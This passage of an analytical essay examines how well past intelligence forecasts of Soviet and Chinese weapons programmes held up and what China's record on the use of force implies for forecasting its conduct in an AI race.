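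Leaders may also ignore the best evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* looked at how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders often paid more attention to vivid personal impressions than to costly signals, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's weapons. So even if a government shows its intentions, its rival's leader and analysts may reach different conclusions about them.

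### When patterns do hold

Kent thought that foreign leaders are usually predictable, and he listed the conditions that make them so: the leader is sane, has to discuss the decision with others, understands his country's traditional interests, and is well informed.

The last condition seems to have failed in 1962. Khrushchev did discuss the missiles with his colleagues, and one of them, Anastas Mikoyan, had doubts. But Khrushchev badly misjudged how Washington would react. Kent suspected that Moscow trusted stolen secrets more than its own ambassador's reports. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that his government had not told him about the missiles.

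A forecaster can partly check these conditions before relying on a government's record. They are least likely to hold in a personalist regime whose agencies each report to the leader separately.

A government's deepest interests are also a more reliable guide to its conduct than its usual methods. In 1962, Moscow broke its pattern of not putting missiles abroad, but it still did not want a war with the United States. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles once he understood how great the danger was, much as the analysts' view of a cautious Soviet leadership implied.

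Even if a government's interests stay the same, its past conduct may not be a reliable guide once it becomes stronger, because it may accept more risk in pursuing them. One critic in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026) argues that China's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have not changed.

A pattern deserves more trust if it has already held at high stakes. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even during the Cuban missile crisis and several other dangerous crises. Restraint in those crises is much better evidence than decades of restraint in peacetime, but there have been few of them. If there have been ten, and the chance of nuclear use was 26 percent in each, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through all ten without it.

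Physical constraints are often the firmest basis for a forecast, because a government cannot do what it lacks the means to do. They also make secrets harder to keep. Moscow could hide the purpose of the Cuban operation for a while, but it had to send tens of thousands of troops and dozens of shiploads of equipment across the Atlantic.

A constraint may block one plan and leave another open. Before October 1973, Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt did need those to retake the whole Sinai peninsula. But President Anwar Sadat planned a more limited attack: his army would cross the Suez Canal and stay close to it, protected by anti-aircraft missiles.

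The main physical constraint in AI is computing power. A government without enough advanced chips and electricity cannot train a leading model this year, whatever its leaders want, so forecasters can be fairly confident that it won't. But the government could still steal a finished model, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

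## How well did past forecasts of rivals' weapons programmes do?

American forecasters were often badly wrong about what the Soviet Union would build next, though once they had satellites they usually knew what it had already begun to build. In the late 1950s they expected far too many missiles, and in the 1960s too few. In the late 1970s they thought Soviet missiles were much more accurate than they were. Later photographs and archives revealed many of the true figures, so these forecasts are the closest precedent we can check for forecasting a rival's AI programme.

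### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then sharply raised the forecasts in their National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint assessments for senior officials. Critics of President Eisenhower, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 election campaign, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

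| Forecast made | For | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Number later found |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | up to 700 | no more than 209 |
| June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | no more than 209 |

Most of these figures come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The figure of 500 was an estimate of what Moscow could do. In February 1960 the agencies made their first forecast of what it probably would do, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

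That forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, shows how the analysts reasoned. They had little evidence of where any missiles were, so they calculated how many Moscow would need to attack American targets. To be very confident of severely damaging bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, it would need 400 to 500 on launchers by mid-1961. That would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on 140 to 200, which they thought would give Moscow a substantial deterrent and some ability to strike first.

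The head of Air Force intelligence believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority". He forecast that it would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while his colleagues forecast 350 to 450. The lowest forecast for mid-1961, about 140 from the Army and Navy, was still 35 times the actual number.

The services also read the same evidence in opposite ways. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long stretch in 1958–59, the Air Force inferred that the missile worked and that Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble, and they were right. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their bulky first ICBMs and wait for a better one. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made more accurate ICBM forecasts, so the American error came from assumptions as well as missing facts.

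The estimators decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. That was true, but the lack of evidence should still have counted for something. Suppose that a large Soviet force would have had 19 groups of launchers scattered at random, that a small force would have had one, and that American photographs covered a tenth of the likely areas:

- The chance of missing all 19 groups is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent.
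- The chance of missing a single group is 90 percent.

An analyst who began by thinking a small Soviet force and a larger one equally likely should have become 87 percent confident that the force was small. A real analyst could not have been that confident, because Soviet planners might have kept their launchers away from the routes of American spy planes.

Satellites settled the question in 1961. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were likely to be, and a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. If 19 groups of launchers were scattered across the country and half the country was covered, the chance of missing all 19 would be about one in 500,000.

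The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about missiles aimed at Europe. In February 1960 they expected about 250 medium-range launchers in mid-1963. By September 1961 they expected 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers in 1962–63. They had assumed that Moscow would give priority to threatening the United States.

### Too few missiles

After the missile gap disappeared, many critics of the arms race believed that Washington regularly exaggerated the Soviet threat. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected 51 long-range forecasts from the annual statements of American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1971, many of them newly declassified. Each gave a low and a high figure for a type of Soviet weapon. Wohlstetter compared the forecasts with what American officials later believed the Soviet Union had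 deployed.

| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Midpoint of forecast as share of actual number | Midpoint as share of actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not given |

The last column is the harder test because it excludes what the forecasters could already see. If a country has 200 missiles, a forecaster predicts it will have 300, and it later has 500, she has predicted 60 percent of the total but only a third of the increase.

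The low figure never exceeded the actual number, and the high figure reached it only nine times. So the forecasters' ranges contained the actual number in 18 percent of cases, which is very poor calibration for ranges meant to show uncertainty.

Forecasts did far better on launchers that the Soviet Union had already started building. On average, forecasts of how many would be finished by a given date were 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles. An ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to complete, so satellites gave good warning of the force a year ahead but little warning five years ahead.

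Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. Many also assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American theory that a couple of hundred missiles able to destroy cities were enough to deter an attack. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly that many, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was no indication that it wanted a force as large as America's. Two years later it had 570 ICBMs and was still building. When construction paused, perhaps because of the weather or because a new model was coming, commentators announced that the programme was levelling off.

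His 51 cases are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only four types of weapon in one country over one decade. A defence secretary who failed to foresee the ICBM build-up would be wrong about it several years in a row. But the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also found a general tendency to underestimate Soviet forces in that decade. It put the ICBM underestimate at about the same number of launchers as the earlier overestimate, but a much smaller share of the force.

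The sharpest criticism came from Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared alongside the second part of Wohlstetter's article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). They said that no serious analyst believed in "invariable" overestimation, and that Wohlstetter had counted only what suited his case. He left out missile quality, where American forecasters had expected better accuracy and multiple warheads sooner than they arrived, and Soviet missile defences. Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, recalled an estimate that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

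This criticism limits Wohlstetter's finding but does not overturn it. American forecasts of the number of Soviet missiles and bombers were too low for a decade. That does not show that they underestimated the overall Soviet threat, since a smaller force of very accurate missiles can be more dangerous than a larger, less accurate one.

Halperin and Stone described a pattern that may be more useful than either side's average. They thought American analysts were slow to expect a Soviet breakthrough, such as the atomic bomb or Sputnik, and then too quick to expect mass production. When mass production finally began, the analysts were surprised by how long it went on.

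### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the official estimates had been too low. According to a later account by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the board proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". In 1976 outside panels known as Team B examined the same intelligence as the government's analysts. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

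Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. The team thought the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The number that year was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

Another panel argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies believed. After the Cold War, Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the estimates against the papers of a Soviet defence official. Analysts measure accuracy by the median miss, the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land:

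| Soviet ICBMs with multiple warheads | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First versions, from 1974 | 470 m, lowered to about 400 m after Team B | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The original estimate was already too generous to Soviet engineers, and Team B's challenge moved it further from the truth.

Such errors mattered because a missile has to land very close to an underground silo to destroy it. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and its median miss is *m*, the chance that it succeeds is:

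*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*m*)²)

As an illustration, assume that *R* is 300 metres and that the Soviet Union fires two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos. If the median miss is 250 metres, each warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying its silo, and about 136 silos survive. If it is 400 metres, the chance is 32 percent and about 458 survive. An analyst who estimated 250 metres when the true figure was 400 would therefore predict less than a third of the missiles that would really survive.

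In the late 1970s American officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. In 1981 the CIA still expected that throughout the 1980s Soviet ICBMs would in theory be able to destroy most of the warheads on those missiles. Podvig calculated that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated.

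Team B also inferred too much about Soviet aims from Soviet weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes Podvig's conclusion that the inertia of the military industry, and the lack of any way to contain it, mainly drove the build-up. He added that Moscow still wanted military advantage, or at least parity. An analyst can easily mistake thousands of new warheads for evidence of a plan when industrial inertia produced them.

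Some of Team B's complaints had merit. An internal review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* reprinted extracts from Team B's report and argued that some of the pitfalls it identified persist, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

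In 1968 the economist James Schlesinger, who later became defence secretary, complained about these swings (Balzer, 2024). He said Americans had gone from seeing the Soviets as brutes who understood only force to seeing them as partners as civilised as themselves. The first image led to exaggerated fears in the 1950s, and in the 1960s the second led people to expect that Moscow would forgo a costly build-up.

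### China's warheads

American forecasts of China's nuclear forces have swung too. In 1967 McNamara thought China unlikely to have a significant number of ICBMs before the mid-1970s, and the government used the prospect of a Chinese ICBM force to justify building missile defences. By 1974 officials expected China to have 20 to 30 ICBMs before the end of the decade. China did not test an ICBM over its full range until May 1980.

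Later forecasts counted warheads:

| Forecast | Warheads forecast | Later American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | more than 800 by 1994 | fewer than 300 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s |
| Pentagon, 2020 | at least double the low 200s by 2030 | more than 400 by the end of 2021 |
| Pentagon, 2021 | at least 1,000 by 2030 | low 600s at the end of 2024 |

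The Chinese government does not publish the size of its arsenal, so the figures in the last column are also estimates. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces independently, estimated that China had about 320 warheads in 2020.

China's leaders kept a small nuclear arsenal for decades after 1984, although rapid expansion had seemed natural at the time because the superpowers were expanding their strategic forces and China was introducing new missiles. By the Pentagon's own count, China later doubled its arsenal in little more than a year, even though in 2020 a doubling in ten years had looked like a big change.

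In the summer of 2021, independent researchers studying commercial satellite images found more than 200 missile silos under construction in China's western deserts. The Pentagon raised its forecast of China's warhead numbers that autumn. A year later it projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if the recent pace of growth continued.

In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China's total had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because warhead production had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. At the average pace from 2020 to 2024, about 100 warheads a year, China would have roughly 1,200 by the end of 2030, while if growth stopped it would have about 600. The choice between these projections depends on what Chinese leaders want the weapons for, which analysts cannot tell from the silos. Nor can they easily tell from satellite images whether a closed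 silo has a missile in it.

### What carries over to AI

Like a missile silo, a large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Analysts can watch the construction, estimate the power supply and track sales of chips. So their forecasts of a rival's computing power a year ahead may be fairly good, as forecasts of half-built launchers were. They will know much less about data centres whose construction has not begun.

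A rival's algorithms are more like missile accuracy than missile numbers. By the mid-1970s American intelligence knew how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had but still misjudged what they could do. Suppose an analyst believes a rival has 100,000 AI chips, give or take 20 percent, but its methods might make each chip anywhere from a third to three times as productive as one in her own country. The rival then has the equivalent of between 27,000 and 360,000 of her country's chips. Learning that the count is exactly 100,000 only narrows the range to between 33,000 and 300,000.

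Even the chips can be hard to count. DeepSeek said it had trained the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, while the head of an American AI company claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000. Both could be right, because a company doesn't have to use all its chips to train one model.

Analysts of AI can repeat the mistake of treating what a rival could do as what it will do. China could combine its companies' chips in one giant project, just as the Soviet Union could have built 500 ICBMs by 1961. An analyst needs separate evidence to forecast that China will do so, such as government orders to the companies or construction on that scale.

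Worst-case forecasting will be tempting for the same reason it was in the Cold War, when analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster but an overestimate would only waste money. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", still defended this view in his reply to Wohlstetter. He wrote that about 30 percent of the intelligence community feared a gap in 1960. He argued that a government that did nothing was gambling with national destruction, even though people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

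That is a reasonable argument about how large a safety margin to plan for, but a poor reason to change the forecast. If an analyst's best guess is 100 missiles and she reports 150 to be safe, a planner who doesn't know she has already added a margin will add his own 50 percent and prepare for 225. The argument also leaves out how the rival may respond to the extra weapons.

Institutional interests are harder to correct for. The Air Force ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, and its estimates of the Soviet threat were the highest. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and made the lowest estimates, which were closer to the truth. So an institution's interest is a reason to check its forecast, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. AI companies that want lighter regulation may benefit if people think China is close behind, and chipmakers that want to sell to China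 may benefit if people think export controls have failed, but either claim could be correct.

Overcorrection may be the easiest error to repeat. Forecasters surprised by a Chinese model may start to see every new release as a sign that China is about to take the lead. If China then falls behind, they may dismiss it just before it catches up. One safeguard is to write down, before the next surprise, what evidence would change a forecast.

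Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the analogy and summarised the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI systems are digital and difficult to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Many scholars therefore reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that one could occur in military AI.

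Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for example by showing which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI. Most of the objections she reports are to copying nuclear institutions. They apply less to learning from past forecasting errors, because those errors came largely from secrecy and the forecasters' own assumptions.

However, the objection about general uses does affect forecasting. An ICBM had one purpose, so analysts who counted launchers learned something about the threat even when they misread Soviet aims. A Chinese data centre might run shopping apps this year and train a military system the next without looking any different from above.

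## Does China's record on the use of force show what it would do with a lead in AI?

China's past conduct helps forecasters judge when its government will use force against its neighbours and whether it will warn them first. It is a much weaker guide to what the government would do with a large lead in AI, because China has never had that kind of advantage over the United States and some of its restraint may have come from weakness.

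### The argument from restraint

Many American politicians and AI executives say the United States must win the AI race because a Chinese lead would threaten free societies. That worry can mean several things. China might overthrow Western governments, its success might lead other countries to copy its system, or its rulers might use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Some critics of the race answer the fear of conquest by pointing to China's past:

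1. China has rarely fought far from its borders or tried to overthrow foreign governments.
2. It has one acknowledged military base overseas, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. The United States has hundreds of bases and dozens of allies.
3. Its leaders feel no duty to convert other countries. In *On China* (2011), Henry Kissinger contrasted the American belief in spreading American values with a Chinese tradition that does not seek converts.
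4. Governments keep much the same aims when they become more powerful.
5. Therefore a China with a lead in AI would be unlikely to overthrow Western governments.

The critics seldom state the assumption that aims stay the same, but the conclusion depends on it. The argument also covers only conquest, so it leaves open whether China would, for example, sell AI surveillance to friendly dictators.

### Checking the facts

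Some versions of the argument from China's record falsely claim that China has never attacked a country it does not border. Around 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He fought a war in Sri Lanka and carried off a local ruler. In 1662 Koxinga, a general loyal to the fallen Ming, drove the Dutch from Taiwan. Kublai Khan sent fleets against Japan and Java while he ruled China, although one could call those Mongol wars. In January 1974 the People's Republic took several of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam, which had no land border with China.

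Counting only distant wars also leaves out too much, because an empire that attacks only its neighbours can still expand far, as each conquest gives it new neighbours. Since 1949 China has fought American-led forces in Korea (1950–53), and it has also fought India (1962), the Soviet Union (1969) and Vietnam (1979). It has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, while the United States has fought several.

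The claim about ideology fits today's China better than Mao's. Mao's government trained and armed communist rebels abroad, including in Burma, and his successors gradually stopped. The same regime therefore changed its aims within a few decades. Although the change was in a peaceful direction, it is a reason to doubt that aims stay fixed.

China spends about 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, but its economy is so large that this is still the world's second-biggest military budget. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, though it is expanding its arsenal quickly.

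The People's Republic has seldom sent troops to fight outside its own region, and it has never overthrown a distant government by force.

### Settlements and uses of force

The most systematic evidence comes from *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel, 2008), which lists the 23 disputes between 1949 and 2005 in which China and another government claimed the same land. An earlier article by Fravel, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), found that China had settled 17 of them, usually receiving less than half of the disputed land. China used force in six of the 23.

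Although 17 and 6 add up to 23, China did not settle 17 disputes peacefully and fight over the rest. Fravel's list divides like this:

| | China used force | China did not use force |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by 2005 | 2 (Vietnamese border, eastern Russian border) | 15 |
| Not settled by 2005 | 4 (India, Taiwan, Paracel Islands, Spratly Islands) | 2 (Bhutan, Senkaku Islands) |

China started using force 16 times in those six disputes, including five times over Taiwan. It seized less than 3 percent of all the land it had contested.

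These figures do not measure how often China goes to war. Fravel left out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because its main purpose was not to win territory. He included China's 1994 occupation of Mischief Reef in the Spratlys, although nobody fired a shot. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) treats that occupation as a case in which China did not use military force.

China's reasons for using force matter more to a forecaster than how often it did so. Fravel argues that China mostly used force when its position in a dispute was getting worse, because its opponent was tightening its hold on the land or building up forces nearby. In the summer of 1954, for example, Mao feared that the United States would sign a defence treaty with Taiwan and make the island's separation permanent. That September, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast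 that Taiwan's government held. The shelling failed to prevent the treaty, which the United States and Taiwan signed in December.

If this pattern carried over to AI, China would be most dangerous when it was falling behind, because it would then have a reason for a preventive attack. Some American analysts already fear that a declining China would act aggressively, although China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* reports that China's leaders expect their influence to grow. But the pattern may not carry over, because Fravel looked at the balance within each dispute, meaning the land each side held and the forces it could bring there, rather than a country's overall position in the world.

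Fravel argues that Chinese leaders gave up land when they felt insecure at home, for instance after the 1959 revolt in Tibet and the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. In return, they wanted neighbours to deny help to rebels or to trade more. He calls such behaviour peaceful but warns that its source is "not necessarily benign". If AI made the Communist Party safe from rebellion, its leaders would have less reason to compromise.

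Still, China compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, when its power was growing rapidly. It has not reopened the borders it settled, according to *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors' territorial integrity* (MIT Center for International Studies). China is now far stronger than Laos or Tajikistan and could probably demand more from them. Its restraint towards them is better evidence of how it would use a lead in AI than its restraint towards the United States, though the land is worth much less to Beijing than Taiwan is.

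### The warnings before an attack

China has usually warned its opponents before fighting them. *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan* (Whiting, 2001) examined eight of its military engagements. According to a summary of the findings in Wilson Quarterly's *China's Rap Sheet*, Chinese leaders exaggerated the threat they faced and were willing to fight a stronger enemy, but they managed the risks carefully. After warning the enemy, they tried to seize the initiative.

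Godwin and Miller explain how to read the warnings. Chinese statements carry different degrees of authority, and in a serious dispute they move up a ladder:

- **Foreign ministry:** a spokesman's remark, then a formal ministry statement, then a statement in the name of the whole government.
- ***People's Daily*:** a "commentator" article, then an editorial, and on very rare occasions an article by the editorial department.
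- **Leaders:** a minister, then a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, then the head of the party.

The wording of China's warnings also moves from hints to open threats. China gave such warnings before it entered the Korean War, attacked India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its opponents still did not know where or when it would attack, and the Americans did not expect the Chinese troops who crossed into Korea at night.

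There have been partial exceptions. In March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. Godwin and Miller consider this the one case in which China may have risked a major war without a clear warning. In January 1974, Beijing threatened South Vietnam over the Spratly Islands and then took the Paracels.

A warning, like other signs of war, does not by itself make an attack likely. China issued warnings over Taiwan in 1991, 1999 and 2003–04, and no attack followed.

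China might stop giving warnings before it attacks if it had a large lead in AI. Godwin and Miller thought China would attack without warning only if it could win quickly and leave its opponent unable to respond. They found one possible example, the Paracels, where South Vietnam was already losing a war and American troops had gone home. They thought China could not expect such a result against the United States. Its leaders might expect one if they had a decisive lead in AI.

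Some attacks also depend on surprise. A government planning a cyberattack has a strong reason to stay quiet, because a warned opponent can look for the weakness and fix it. Whiting had a similar worry about Taiwan. Past warnings gave China time to gather its troops, but a missile strike would take less time to prepare and benefit more from surprise.

### What a weak country cannot show

In 1895 the United States had a huge industrial economy but a tiny army, and it had seldom fought overseas, so a European might have dismissed it as a military threat. In 1898 it went to war with Spain and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. Even people who find China's restraint reassuring concede that this is a difficult case for them.

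The European could have made a better forecast by looking at how Americans treated weaker neighbours. In the 1840s the United States had annexed Texas and then fought Mexico, which lost about half its territory, counting Texas. A country's conduct where it is already stronger may predict its future conduct better than its conduct elsewhere.

States with a military lead have not always used it to overthrow a rival. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to overthrow the Soviet government. But at first it had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Neither example is very close to a large lead in AI, and there are few others in history.

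China's restraint towards the United States is weak evidence for the same reason. Godwin and Miller say that China's awareness of American power partly explains why no crisis between the two countries since the Korean War has led to direct fighting. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during Chinese missile tests. Since then, according to The National Interest's *The Stability of Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait*, Chinese leaders have assumed that war with Taiwan means war with the United States. *Deterrence Theory and Chinese Behavior* concludes that outsiders have needed very high-level threats to deter China from using force. If a lead in AI made American threats less frightening, it would weaken one of the main causes of that restraint.

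### Hiding and biding

An ambitious government may also behave well on purpose while it is weak. For years Chinese foreign policy followed a maxim associated with Deng Xiaoping, often translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". The Chinese phrase can also mean keeping a low profile, so it does not prove that anyone planned to dominate other countries later. But it is unclear how much a forecaster can learn from a state's good behaviour while it is weak.

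Suppose she thinks the Chinese government is equally likely to be benign, with no wish to dominate distant countries, or ambitious, with a plan to do so once it can. In game theory these hidden aims are the government's type. She expects a benign government always to show restraint and an ambitious one to show it 90 percent of the time, because it is still too weak to gain much by acting. When she sees restraint, her probability that the government is benign becomes:

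0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

She has learned almost nothing. Whether repeated restraint would teach her more depends on why an ambitious government behaves well. If it decides afresh each time, with a 10 percent chance of acting on its ambitions, it has only a 35 percent chance of showing restraint ten times in a row. A long clean record would then be strong evidence against ambition.

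But an ambitious government might have decided once, long ago, to hide its ambitions until it was strong and the stakes were high. The 90 percent is then the chance that such a government chooses to hide, and restraint after the first occasion adds no evidence of its intentions. Game theorists call it pooling when governments of different types behave alike, so that their behaviour does not reveal which is which.

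The table gives the probability that the government is benign after a clean record:

| Occasions | If it decides afresh each time | If hiding is a settled strategy | If she thinks both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

In the last column her probability can never rise above 0.69, however long the record.

China has used force 16 times over territory alone. These cases do not settle what it would do with a lead in AI, because a government with no wish to dominate the world might still fight over land it considers its own.

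Hiding ambitions for decades would also be difficult, because China has had several leaders since 1949 and each would have had to keep to the plan. A simpler possibility is that nobody is hiding anything, but some future leader will want more once China can get more. Past restraint would be no more informative in that case, because the ambition would not exist yet.

### Taiwan and repression at home

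Forecasters could instead look at places where the Chinese government already has overwhelming power, or where it claims the right to rule. In Xinjiang it has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. It promised Britain in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover. But in 2020 it imposed a national security law on the city, and courts there have since jailed many opposition politicians.

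This reference class avoids the problem of weakness, because nobody in Xinjiang or Hong Kong could stop Beijing. But a government can crush dissent in territory it considers its own without wanting to rule other countries. The class is therefore better evidence of how Beijing would use AI at home, where it would probably tighten control, than of whether it would threaten Western governments.

Taiwan falls between the two. Beijing considers it part of China, but it governs itself and has its own army and informal American protection. A Chinese white paper from 2000, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flash Point Taiwan*, listed conditions for using force, including Taiwan's separation from China, a foreign occupation of the island, and its leaders' refusal to negotiate reunification. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an attack would change the AI race.

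A lead in AI would probably make Beijing press harder for Taiwan, though not necessarily invade. *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* describes China's conduct in those years as coercive diplomacy, in which China kept up its threats until Taiwan and the United States changed their policies. In China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy*, Siebens and his colleagues argue that an invasion is unlikely. Whiting thought there were too many contingencies to predict what China would do about Taiwan, and an AI lead would add another.

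Not everyone who considers China a dissatisfied power expects it to seek control of the West. An article in Melbourne Asia Review argues that since 1949 China has wanted to change the international order around it, because it could not feel secure with a rival great power on its borders or near its coast. On that view, a China with a lead in AI would try to push American forces out of East Asia. That would be a huge change for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but it would not mean overthrowing Western governments.

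### When suspicion is not evidence

The argument that China hides its ambitions can go too far. Some people treat both Chinese aggression and Chinese restraint as proof of ambition, so nothing China does could reassure them.

A consistent forecaster cannot count both aggression and restraint as evidence that China is ambitious, though restraint may be only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose she sees a 50 percent chance that China's government is ambitious, and a 5 percent chance that it will soon do something only an ambitious government would do. If it does, her estimate of ambition rises to 100 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 47 percent, because the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, must equal the 50 percent she started with.

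If she believes that ambitious governments always hide their ambitions successfully, seeing restraint leaves her estimate at 50 percent. Her suspicion then rests entirely on her starting estimate, which she needs to justify on other grounds, such as how rising powers have usually behaved. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, complains that worst-case descriptions of China remove any need to work out the limits of the threat.

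Conduct is informative when an ambitious government could gain by acting now and would probably get away with it. There are a few places to look:

- **Weak neighbours.** Suppose a benign government would leave its settled borders alone 90 percent of the time, and an ambitious one 60 percent. China's respect for those borders then raises the chance that it is benign from 50 to 60 percent, which is more than the forecaster learned from restraint towards a stronger rival. On the other hand, China has built villages on land claimed by Bhutan, a tiny country that can do little about it.
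- **Distant countries.** China is gaining the means to operate far from Asia. If it starts building combat bases there or sending troops to install friendly governments, the argument from restraint will lose its main premises. If it has the means for many years and does neither, the argument will become stronger.
- **Leads it already has.** China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new controls on exporting them, and within weeks it suspended those controls for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. That suggests a government willing to use a technological advantage to bargain. But rare earths could never have given it the power to overthrow a rival, so the episode cannot show whether it would want to.

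## What have AI race forecasts assumed about Beijing, and what has it done?

The best-known forecasts of an AI race assumed that China's leaders would come to believe they could not let the United States build superintelligence first, and would pool the country's chips and researchers to get there before it. By December 2026 there was no public sign that they had done so. The Chinese government was pressing companies to catch up with American models and to spread AI through the economy, but it was also keeping out most of the American chips that would have helped them do so. Scholars disagree about whether this is a race and, if it is, what China's goal is.

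### What the forecasters expected

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as skilled people, by about 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He thought China was behind mainly because its companies had bet less on large models. He also thought it could still catch up, because it builds power plants much faster than the United States, its chipmakers could already make fairly advanced chips, and its spies could steal the algorithms.

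He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. He also expected Communist Party leaders to make extraordinary efforts to compete once they understood what AGI meant.

Aschenbrenner had good evidence for what he wrote about electricity. But his claim that China would make extraordinary efforts rested on his view of what any government would do if it believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power, so it holds only if China's leaders believe that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he also seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive attack, and could then either intimidate China's government into accepting American safety rules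 or overthrow it at a tolerable cost.

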